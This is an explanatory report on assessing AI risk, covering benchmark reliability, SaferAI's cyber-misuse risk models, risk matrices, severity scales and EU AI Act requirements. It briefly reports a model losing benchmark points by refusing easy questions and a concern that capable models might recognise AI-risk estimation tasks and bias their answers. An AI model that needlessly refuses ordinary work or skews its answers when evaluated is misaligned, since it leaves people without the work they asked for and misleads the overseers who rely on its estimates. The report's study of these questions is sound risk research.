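*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested how far single-try scores reflect reliability. The researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total, that most people find easy. One example is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required four correct tries on each of a family's four questions, 16 in total, the average for these models fell to 86%. The stricter measure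 also widened small gaps between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

The 86% also reflects how the errors are distributed. If the five best models had a 3% chance of error on every try, regardless of the question, they would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. They do better because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries.

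The X-ray tool's 5% miss rate is ambiguous in the same way. The tool may have a 5% chance of missing any collapsed lung, or it may always miss one kind of collapse that happens to make up 5% of the test images. In the second case, a repeat image won't help patients with that kind of collapse, and a hospital that treats many of them will have a much higher P1 than the test suggested.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their percentages don't show how often these models err in ordinary work. A more representative benchmark would still measure only the error rate, which is one factor in the likelihood of harm.

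### Estimating when data are lacking

Software faults don't fit easily into this arithmetic. A pump valve wears out at random, and its maker can count failures per thousand hours. A programming fault is systematic, meaning it causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, and nobody knows how often that will be until somebody finds the fault. The international guidance on ISO 14971, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), deals with systematic and random faults separately and has a separate clause on risks whose probability cannot be estimated.

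Makers of medical software often avoid estimating the probability of a software fault by assuming that it will occur, and estimate only what follows. Under the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of hazardous software failure when they assigned their software to a safety class.

Suppose the X-ray tool can't read the image format of one make of scanner, so it misses every collapsed lung on those scanners' images. If these scanners supply a tenth of the hospital's images, they produce 100 images of collapsed lungs a year. With a 4% chance of harm from each miss, the fault would cause 4 harms a year, twice as many as the tool's ordinary misses cause across the whole hospital. The provider doesn't know whether this fault exists, but it now knows that checking each scanner's format at installation is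 worth the effort.

The assumption works less well for errors that the provider can measure. If the provider assumed that the tool missed every collapsed lung, raising the share it flagged from 95% to 99% would not change the estimate, although it would prevent four in five of the misses. The assumption also gives a far-fetched fault the same probability as a common one. A sensible provider would use measured rates for the tool's recognition errors and keep the assumption for faults whose rates it can't measure.

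To estimate quantities such as P2, the provider may have to use expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' judgement into numbers. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The provider of the X-ray tool might ask emergency doctors how many of 100 patients with an unnoticed collapsed lung would suffer lasting injury because of a longer wait. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and answer again. Unlike a survey, this lets them revise their estimates if, for example, a doctor who gave an unusually high figure knows something the others don't.

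### SaferAI's nine cyber-misuse models

The most detailed attempt to use elicitation for advanced AI comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. It published two companion papers in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues described the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to criminals and states that use AI in cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

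1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or near-duplicates, or in which AI would make little difference. Nine remained, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI, from historical data and expert review.
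4. Choose indicators of AI capability. The researchers used two benchmarks of security tasks.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk for the scenario.

The factors extend the P1 × P2 calculation to a whole year and add the size of the loss:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

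Expected damage is the product of the four factors, so modest changes in each compound. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

The researchers tested their baseline review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer can spot deliberately falsified figures.

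For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss the results and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and give a range and a written reason for each. Murray and colleagues estimated that one model takes up to a month of part-time work.

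That was too expensive to repeat eight times, so the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other scenarios. The researchers gave it five expert personas, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences, and had one human expert check for implausible answers. They used a single round because a second had made little difference to the quality of the estimates.

The sixth step uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many times and collects the results. For each draw, the computer picks one expert and takes a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This shows where experts disagree. Suppose one doctor puts the X-ray tool's P2 at 1% and another at 7%. The average is 4%, which gives 2 harms a year, though neither doctor believes that figure. A simulation would produce results around 0.5 and around 3.5, and the provider would see that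 the estimate depends on which doctor is right.

In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It was higher still when the researchers assumed an AI system that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios, AI increased the risk mainly by helping more attackers take part, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed.

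The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The language model's rationale was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. In the espionage model, small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large one. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even where it predicted little change. These two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The seven increases also call for caution, since nearly all rest on one language model's estimates of what language models can do, and the "best AI of the time" dates from October 2025.

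The researchers could compare the human experts with the language model only on the scenario that both had estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, three estimates that are each 70% lower make the total 37 times lower. In the study, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

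The language model's answers also varied less than the humans', perhaps because five personas of one model are less diverse than nine people. The humans became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems. The language model's answers didn't show this pattern, and it sometimes assigned less risk to an AI system that could solve harder tasks.

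The human estimates were not necessarily right. One person gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. Nobody has a true value to check either group's estimates against. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, though they think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first.

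### The case against numbers

Many people doubt that numerical likelihoods mean much for advanced AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the difficulties, following a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. SaferAI researchers helped write it, so these doubts come largely from people who want the method to work. The report covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems, but not harms such as biased recruitment.

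Numerical risk assessment developed in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify most failure modes in advance. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, so any estimate leaves out the scenarios its analysts didn't list. The workshop participants largely accepted this point and concluded that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A developer can still use a lower bound to decide which safeguard to build first, but not to show that the total risk is under some limit, because the missing scenarios could push it over. The objection applies less to the X-ray tool, which has one purpose and works in one kind of queue.

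Even with a good list of scenarios, an estimate can be wrong if one error makes another more likely. Suppose the provider reached its 4% for the X-ray tool by multiplying three probabilities: the queue is long (50%), ward staff don't notice the collapse (40%), and the patient gets worse during the wait (20%). The 40% might come from a study of wards that had no AI tool. If the missing flag reassures staff, so that they overlook 80% of these cases, P2 is 8% and there are 4 harms a year. The product would then be wrong even if each of the three original figures was accurate for the setting where it was measured.

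The number of pairs of factors that might depend on each other grows quickly, from ten in a model with five factors to 45 in a model with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. AI systems also share weaknesses. In one of Kelly and colleagues' question families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. A hospital that bought a second X-ray tool to check the first therefore couldn't multiply the tools' 5% miss rates and expect to miss only 0.25% of collapsed lungs.

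Modellers can partly account for dependence between factors. SaferAI asked its experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, so their answers already reflect some of it. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves more, since someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest. But the models don't link an attack's chance of success to the number of attackers, even though easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Adding every such link wouldn't clearly improve the models, because each needs its own estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra uncertainty can defeat the purpose of adding detail, and see this as a reason to keep models small.

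The lack of data for validation is a harder problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these AI models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and compare their performance on one task with that of novices without it. The result can confirm or correct one factor in the model, much as archived images can establish the X-ray tool's miss rate. Researchers can also vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusions still hold, or build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Even if the models' estimates of annual damage differ, the same safeguard may prevent the most damage in each.

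However, agreement is only limited evidence. Models that draw on the same incident reports can share the same mistake, and a conclusion that holds under every change of inputs may still rest on the wrong scenario. Using language models as estimators is also circular, because they belong to the class of systems whose risk they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise that they are being asked to estimate AI risk and bias their answers. Because so few experts understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, Jackson and colleagues recommend further testing and human oversight rather than a ban.

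Supporters of numerical estimates argue that verbal ones are harder to test. If a developer predicts that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, no outcome can prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if it predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays flat, somebody has to re-examine the model. Numbers also let experts find the exact step on which they disagree. These are good arguments, but the first depends on being able to observe the harm. Companies often don't disclose attacks on them, and AI capabilities and defences change at the same time, so it is hard to say which of them caused a rise or fall in damage. The X-ray tool's provider is much better placed, because it can ask hospitals what happened to the 50 patients and use the answers to correct its estimate.

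Some methods of estimating likelihood fall between words and exact figures. Touzet and colleagues describe semi-quantitative estimation, in which assessors give numerical values to ratings. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands that each span a factor of ten imply less precision than a single figure, and the workshop participants thought even poor data might support such estimates. A band is enough if the acceptable limit is a thousand times higher than the estimate. If the limit falls inside the band, the provider needs better data or a more cautious assumption.

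Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. They would like the same approach for the worst outcomes from advanced AI, but nobody can yet give such guarantees for models whose inner workings their own developers don't fully understand.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

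The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes measures for signatories that provide the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories undertake to model these risks, by tracing how an AI model could lead to harm, and to estimate them.

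Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. A developer that publishes probability distributions and one that writes careful scenarios with verbal ratings could therefore both argue that they comply, and an authority would have no common scale for comparing them. Jackson and colleagues propose that developers produce at least the basic risk models, and that independent evaluators, who have not worked for the developer on the same model, check and challenge them.

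## Severity, and how it is combined with likelihood

Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs. The estimate of two serious harms a year for the X-ray tool does not specify their severity, and each could be a month of breathlessness or a death.

A harm's severity depends on how grave it is for the person at the worst moment, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, and how many people it affects. These dimensions can conflict. For example, spending two days in intensive care and recovering fully is a graver harm than being slightly short of breath for life, but it is brief and reversible. Anyone who ranks the two has to decide which dimension matters more, and measurement can't settle that.

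### Severity scales

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts a five-step scale from Britain's National Health Service that draws on all four dimensions. The middle step covers moderate injuries, 4 to 15 extra days in hospital, and impacts on a small number of patients. The top step covers death, irreversible effects and impacts on a large number of patients. If the X-ray tool kept 300 patients in hospital for five extra days each, the harm would be on the middle step by length of stay but on the top step by number of patients.

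The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military systems, has four categories. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list them for engineers who build AI into aircraft and spacecraft. Three harms from AI systems might fit as follows (the standard's criteria for environmental damage are left out):

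| Category | Harm to people | Monetary loss | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | A patient dies because the X-ray tool delayed her treatment |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | – |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million | A warehouse robot sprains a worker's wrist |
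| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 | A recruitment system wrongly rejects an applicant |

The table barely covers the applicant's harm. The standard covers death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment, and she has suffered none of these. Its definition of monetary loss includes repairs, clean-up and fines, but not lost wages. If a regulator fined the employer $200,000 for discrimination, the rejection would move up to Marginal, although the applicant's loss would be the same. The scale is also too coarse for AI systems that could harm many people at once, because it rates both one death and 10,000 deaths as Catastrophic.

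A provider also has to decide which outcome to rate. Suppose one in ten of the X-ray tool's serious harms is a death, which makes 0.2 deaths and 1.8 lasting injuries a year. The provider would record two deaths a year if it rated every case by the worst outcome, and none if it rated every case by the most common one. It's better to enter the deaths and the injuries separately, each with its own likelihood.

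### Harm to fundamental rights

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives several reasons why harm to rights is hard to measure. Much of it is intangible; for example, someone whose personal data leaked may have lost only her sense of control over her life. People also perceive the same interference differently, and its effects are hard to trace when one system influences millions of later decisions. Above all, harms to different rights have no common unit of measurement. Money is a suitable measure of harm to the right to property, but not of harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 assessment of its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that nobody could quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

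Courts award damages for some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to another country. But the award compensates one claimant, and a provider can't use it to judge whether that transfer was worse than an unfair rejection for a job.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead. When a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case, it ranks those two interests, and many such decisions together reveal an overall order. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also starts from ranks, on the ground that people are unlikely to agree on numbers for harms as different as mental distress and a damaged reputation.

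Gasiola and colleagues combine this ranking with a "severity-first" approach. The assessor first judges how severe an interference would be, and estimates its probability only if the severity passes a threshold. An assessor who started with probability would discard rare harms before learning how severe they were. They find the same order in the Act. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, no matter how rarely a given system would cause harm. For uses on the high-risk list, such as recruitment, probability is considered at the second step, when a provider may argue that its system poses no significant risk.

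The proposal also includes a balancing test. The assessor weighs the expected harm of an unregulated system against the benefits of its purpose, and then weighs the reduction in harm from regulation against the cost of regulating. The test mainly helps decide which legal category a system belongs in. A provider that has to rate one entry in its risk management file gets a sensible sequence of steps, but not a complete rating scale.

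The researchers also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For example, it could collect little data, observe no harm and record a probability of zero. They recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation.

Judging by its headings, Annex C of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard gives non-binding guidance on how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". In law, an interference with a right can be justified, for instance by the rights of other people, so a severity rating can't determine whether it is acceptable. The draft also copies the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers harm to health only if it is serious but covers even minor breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

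Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, derive severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as Novelli and colleagues do. They then break each right into parts and ask whether a particular use of the system promotes or demotes the right. Privacy, for example, includes confidentiality and control over personal information. In their example, a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships promotes privacy if it asks for the students' consent and stores little data. If it skips consent and selects students by low income, it promotes social assistance but demotes privacy. The assessor then asks whether the restriction is suitable and necessary for a legitimate aim, and whether the benefits outweigh the damage to the right. The result is a reasoned verdict rather than a score, and new evidence, such as a hidden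 bias, can overturn it.

### One applicant and a million applicants

Suppose a recruitment system rejects a qualified applicant because of her age. A severity-first assessor can treat the harm as severe enough to examine because lawmakers have already put recruitment on the high-risk list, and would then estimate how often such rejections happen. An assessor using Ferrigno and colleagues' method would rate the harm as more severe if the applicant had been unemployed for a long time, and would then weigh it against the employer's gain from faster screening. Both methods cover this harm, which the military scale does not.

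Suppose the system lowers the chance of an interview by 0.1 percentage points for each of a million applicants. An assessor looking at one applicant at a time would give this the lowest rating on any scale, and a severity-first assessor might stop there. Adding up the ratings doesn't help, because there is no rule for how many "low" harms make a "high" one. Ferrigno and colleagues don't supply such a rule either. According to Gasiola and colleagues, much depends on which event is assessed. The probability that one use of a system causes harm may be tiny, even when the probability that it harms somebody during the year is close to 100%.

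The disadvantage seems small only because it is averaged over all applicants. About 1,000 of them lose a whole interview and the others lose nothing. The provider should rate the severity of a lost interview and account for the 0.1 points in the likelihood. This method doesn't work for harms that are small for everyone. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health slightly. There, the provider has to assess their combined effect on a user over months.

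### Expected harm and the curve behind it

The Act leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply the probability of each possible event E by its severity and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × severity(E)

The result is an average, and very different risks can share the same average. Suppose a company's warehouse robots injure one worker a year on average, in separate accidents. The software that controls a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a leak that injures 1,000 people. The expected harm is one injury a year in both cases. A curve of probability against the size of the harm shows the difference. For each size, it gives the probability of a year with at least that many injuries:

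| Injuries in a year | Warehouse robots | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| At least 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The robots' curve starts high and drops almost at once, while the plant's starts low and stays flat up to 1,000 injuries. The area under each curve is the expected, or average, harm, so an analyst can calculate the average from the curve but not the reverse. But the analyst has to estimate a probability for every size of harm, and both axes still need numbers, which is a problem for rights because harm to them is hard to quantify.

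### Risk matrices

A risk matrix needs only a band for likelihood and a band for severity. The military standard's matrix looks like this:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
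| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The probability levels refer to the life of an item. At 0.2 deaths a year, the X-ray tool would cause about two deaths in ten years at one hospital. That frequency is "Occasional" or "Probable", and the risk is High either way. The chance of a death from a single image is 1 in 500,000, so a provider that measured probability per image could choose "Improbable" and report the same risk as Medium.

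The bands can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix splits likelihood into two bands at 1%, and severity into three bands at 10 and 100 points.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Position in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9% | 90 | 0.81 | Lower likelihood band, middle severity band |
| Risk B | 1.1% | 11 | 0.121 | Higher likelihood band, middle severity band |

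B lands in the higher cell, although A's expected harm is about 6.7 times as large. This happens because B's slightly higher likelihood falls in a higher band, while A's severity is in the same band as B's despite being eight times as large. Moving the band edges would correct the ranking of this pair but misrank another.

Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They may give very different risks the same rating, and two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also concluded that an organisation can't work out from the matrix categories how to divide its safety budget.

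Matrices do worst when the more severe risks are rarer. In Cox's example, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A risk with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 has an expected harm of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high. A risk with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both values are below 0.5. Every medium risk in this example has an expected harm below 0.125, and every low risk has 0.125 or more, so whenever the matrix rates two risks differently, it puts them in the wrong order. A coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox called such matrices "worse than useless". Severe risks are often rarer in practice, because organisations try hardest to prevent the most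 severe accidents.

Some organisations number the steps on each scale and multiply the numbers. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, uses a method of this kind, with the caveat that a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 4 if the steps don't correspond to well-defined intervals.

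### The case for keeping the matrix

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation was −0.81), so the matrix could be expected to rank some risks wrongly, but it put the larger risks in the higher category. The researchers found wrong rankings only after they added invented infections that fitted the same trend. However, the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that a matrix is useful for discussion and for telling high risks from low ones, and should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

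The researchers chose the severity numbers their test depends on. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the common Epstein-Barr virus 100. Multiplying these numbers by frequency makes Epstein-Barr 900 times as great a risk as HIV. Anyone who finds that absurd would change the severity numbers, which would change the "correct" order. Calculating expected harm avoids errors from band edges, but it still requires a judgement about severity.

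Weather services have found a more disciplined use for risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a way to score forecasters' warnings against the weather that follows. In an example with heavy rain in Sydney, a forecaster who gave a warning scored 0.5 and one who failed to warn scored 1.8, where lower is better. The method assumes that the matrix is an adequate model of the risk. Forecasters can keep checking that assumption because it rains often, but an AI developer can't wait for several catastrophes to check it.

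In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that matrices didn't always convey risks better than plain text. Readers understood the matrices better when the labels showed that the steps were unequal, for instance that each was ten times the last.

A matrix therefore seems good enough for a first sorting when the risks differ by much more than the width of a band. It can, for example, separate a sprained wrist from a death. If two risks are as close as A and B, or if spending depends on their order, the provider should compare the underlying numbers.

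### Risk levels for general-purpose AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed a matrix for general-purpose models, with scales that reach from a single death to the collapse of civilisation. Like SaferAI's experts, assessors estimate each step of a scenario on the condition that the previous one has happened. In a simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

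Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can help with a certain attack, a 10% chance that somebody then uses it to attempt the attack, and a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds. The likelihood of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, over the period the assessors chose, such as one year or five.

They then look up the likelihood level (LL) and the harm severity level (HSL). The severity levels also have criteria for economic damage, job losses, social disruption and other harms, but deaths are the easiest to compare. The two levels together give a risk level from 0 to 9:

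| Likelihood | HSL-1: 1+ deaths | HSL-2: 20+ | HSL-3: 700+ | HSL-4: 40,000+ | HSL-5: 3.5 million+ | HSL-6: 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8: at least 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7: at least 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6: at least 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5: at least 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4: at least 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
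| LL-3: at least 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2: at least 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1: at least 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0: below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the scenario is at LL-5 and HSL-3, which gives risk level 4. If a newer model made the attack ten times as likely, the risk level would rise to 5.

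The likelihood bands from LL-8 down to LL-1 are a factor of ten apart. Odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 trillion have no band. The severity bands widen towards the top. Each threshold is roughly the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number, starting with 21, 34 and 55. The last step, from 3.5 million deaths to 500 million, is a factor of about 144. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society.

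Such wide bands make Cox's problem possible here too. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected toll of 200 and gets risk level 7. A 1 in 5,000 chance of 4 million deaths gets only level 6, although its expected toll is 800, four times as high.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that remains. For each group of scenarios, the summary reports the highest risk level rather than the average, because averaging would let an assessor dilute one alarming scenario with twenty harmless ones. The maximum doesn't show how many scenarios reached it, so the output also includes a count of the scenarios in each cell. The framework comes as a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing when the paper appeared, and the paper doesn't report how often separate teams reach the same levels.

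### Rare catastrophes

Risk researchers disagree about whether expected harm, the product of probability and severity, takes enough account of rare and extreme outcomes. Gasiola and colleagues argue that it can overlook them. If the probability is low enough, the product can fall below any threshold, and a system that might cause extreme harm counts as minimal risk.

A defender of expected harm can reply that the average does include catastrophes if the severity scale goes high enough. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which would exceed any sensible threshold. On this view, the problem is scales that stop too early, as the military one does at a single death, or that are too coarse for small probabilities. Hobbs and Li reproduce a NASA scale whose lowest band runs from 0% to 20%, so a one in a million chance gets the same rating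 as a 19% chance.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it works only if somebody knows the small probability. The chemical plant has a 99% chance of getting through any ten years without a leak, so its record will usually look better than the robots'. If the true chance of a leak were 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be ten times as high, but the plant would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a leak. An average also suits losses that recur and that people can recover from. A company can compensate injured workers and redesign its robots, but people could not recover from a catastrophe that ends civilisation.

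Putting severity first also has a weakness, because an analyst with enough imagination can connect almost any system to a disaster. If severity alone determined the risk category, the most far-fetched scenarios would get the most attention. Gasiola and colleagues accept that a very low probability can justify a lower risk category, so their approach also needs an estimate of probability.

For the most capable models, a reasonable compromise is to use severity to choose which scenarios need a careful estimate of likelihood, and to give that estimate as a range. Some of the worst outcomes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions, have never happened, so counting past cases would put their probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues describe a cautious option of using the upper end of the range. Using the lower end avoids unnecessary restrictions but risks underestimating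 a catastrophe.

Rare, extreme outcomes matter more when many products depend on one model. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail each year, and a year with even 30 failures is extremely unlikely. If all the products share one model and a flaw in it causes the failure, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, so the model's developer has to report the chance of a joint failure separately.

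## Removing or reducing risk by design

When a risk fails the acceptability criteria, the provider has to change something, and safety engineers sort the possible changes into three kinds. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or reduces it. A protective measure leaves the hazard in place and puts a barrier between it and the people it could harm. Information and training rely on people to avoid the harm.

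Engineers try to reduce risk first through inherently safe design, then through protective measures, and then through information for users. A kettle that heated water to only 40 °C would be inherently safe, since nobody could scald themselves with it. A locking lid is a protective measure, and a label about dangling cords is information. Because a 40 °C kettle can't make tea, kettle makers have to rely on protective measures and information.

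The case for the order rests on what each kind of control needs in order to work:

- A hazard that no longer exists needs nobody's attention. Tired staff can't bring it back.
- A safeguard can fail. It may break, or people may switch it off because it gets in their way, and they may not notice the loss until they need it.
- A warning can go unread. Even someone who reads and understands it has to remember it months later and be free to act on it.

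If two measures are designed to reduce a risk by the same amount, the provider should expect a larger reduction in practice from the one that depends on fewer things going right. But a reliable guard that removes nine tenths of a risk does more good than a design change that removes a tenth of it, and a provider can use both.

### Does Article 9 rank the measures?

Article 9(5) lists the measures in the order engineers use, but readers disagree about whether that order binds providers. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, Article 9 "does not describe any prioritization", and the ranking comes from the European standard EN 18228. Other readers find a ranking in the Act itself. The disagreement is over a few words in the European Commission's consolidated text.

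| Point | Measure | Condition | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Elimination or reduction through design and development | "in as far as technically feasible" | All risks identified and evaluated under Article 9(2) |
| (b) | Mitigation and control measures | "where appropriate" | "risks that cannot be eliminated" |
| (c) | Information, and training for deployers | None for information; "where appropriate" for training | Not specified |

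Those who see these points as a ranking note that technical feasibility is the only limit in point (a), which doesn't mention cost. Point (b) covers only risks that the provider cannot eliminate, and the provider doesn't know which those are until it has tried to eliminate them.

The introductory sentence supports VDE's position because it requires providers to ensure all three points and gives no sequence. So does a comparison with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which contains nearly the same list but tells manufacturers to follow it "in the following order of priority". EU lawmakers may have left these words out of the AI Act on purpose, or they may have thought the rest of the text made the order clear.

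VDE seems right that the Act contains no express ranking, but this matters little for design because point (a) is a separate duty. Under either reading, a provider that could feasibly correct its recruitment filter's training data can't skip that step and rely on recruiters to spot unfair rejections.

The dispute matters more for the choice between safeguards and information. Providers must always give information but need safeguards only "where appropriate", so a provider might argue that a clear instruction made a safeguard unnecessary. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard would make that argument harder. It has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control", and VDE describes information and training as the standard's last resort. The maker of the X-ray tool must follow the ranking regardless, because medical-device law imposes it.

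### Design measures for a learned system

A learned system gets its behaviour from training data, so if the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung, there is no faulty line of code for its designers to correct. They can still change the design in several ways.

Manufacturers can reduce risk by narrowing the intended purpose, as long as the software enforces the limit. A limit stated only in the manual informs users but doesn't change the design. Triage tools typically check the type of scan or the part of the body before they process an image (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). Similarly, an X-ray tool intended for adults could read the patient's age from the image file and refuse to process images of children.

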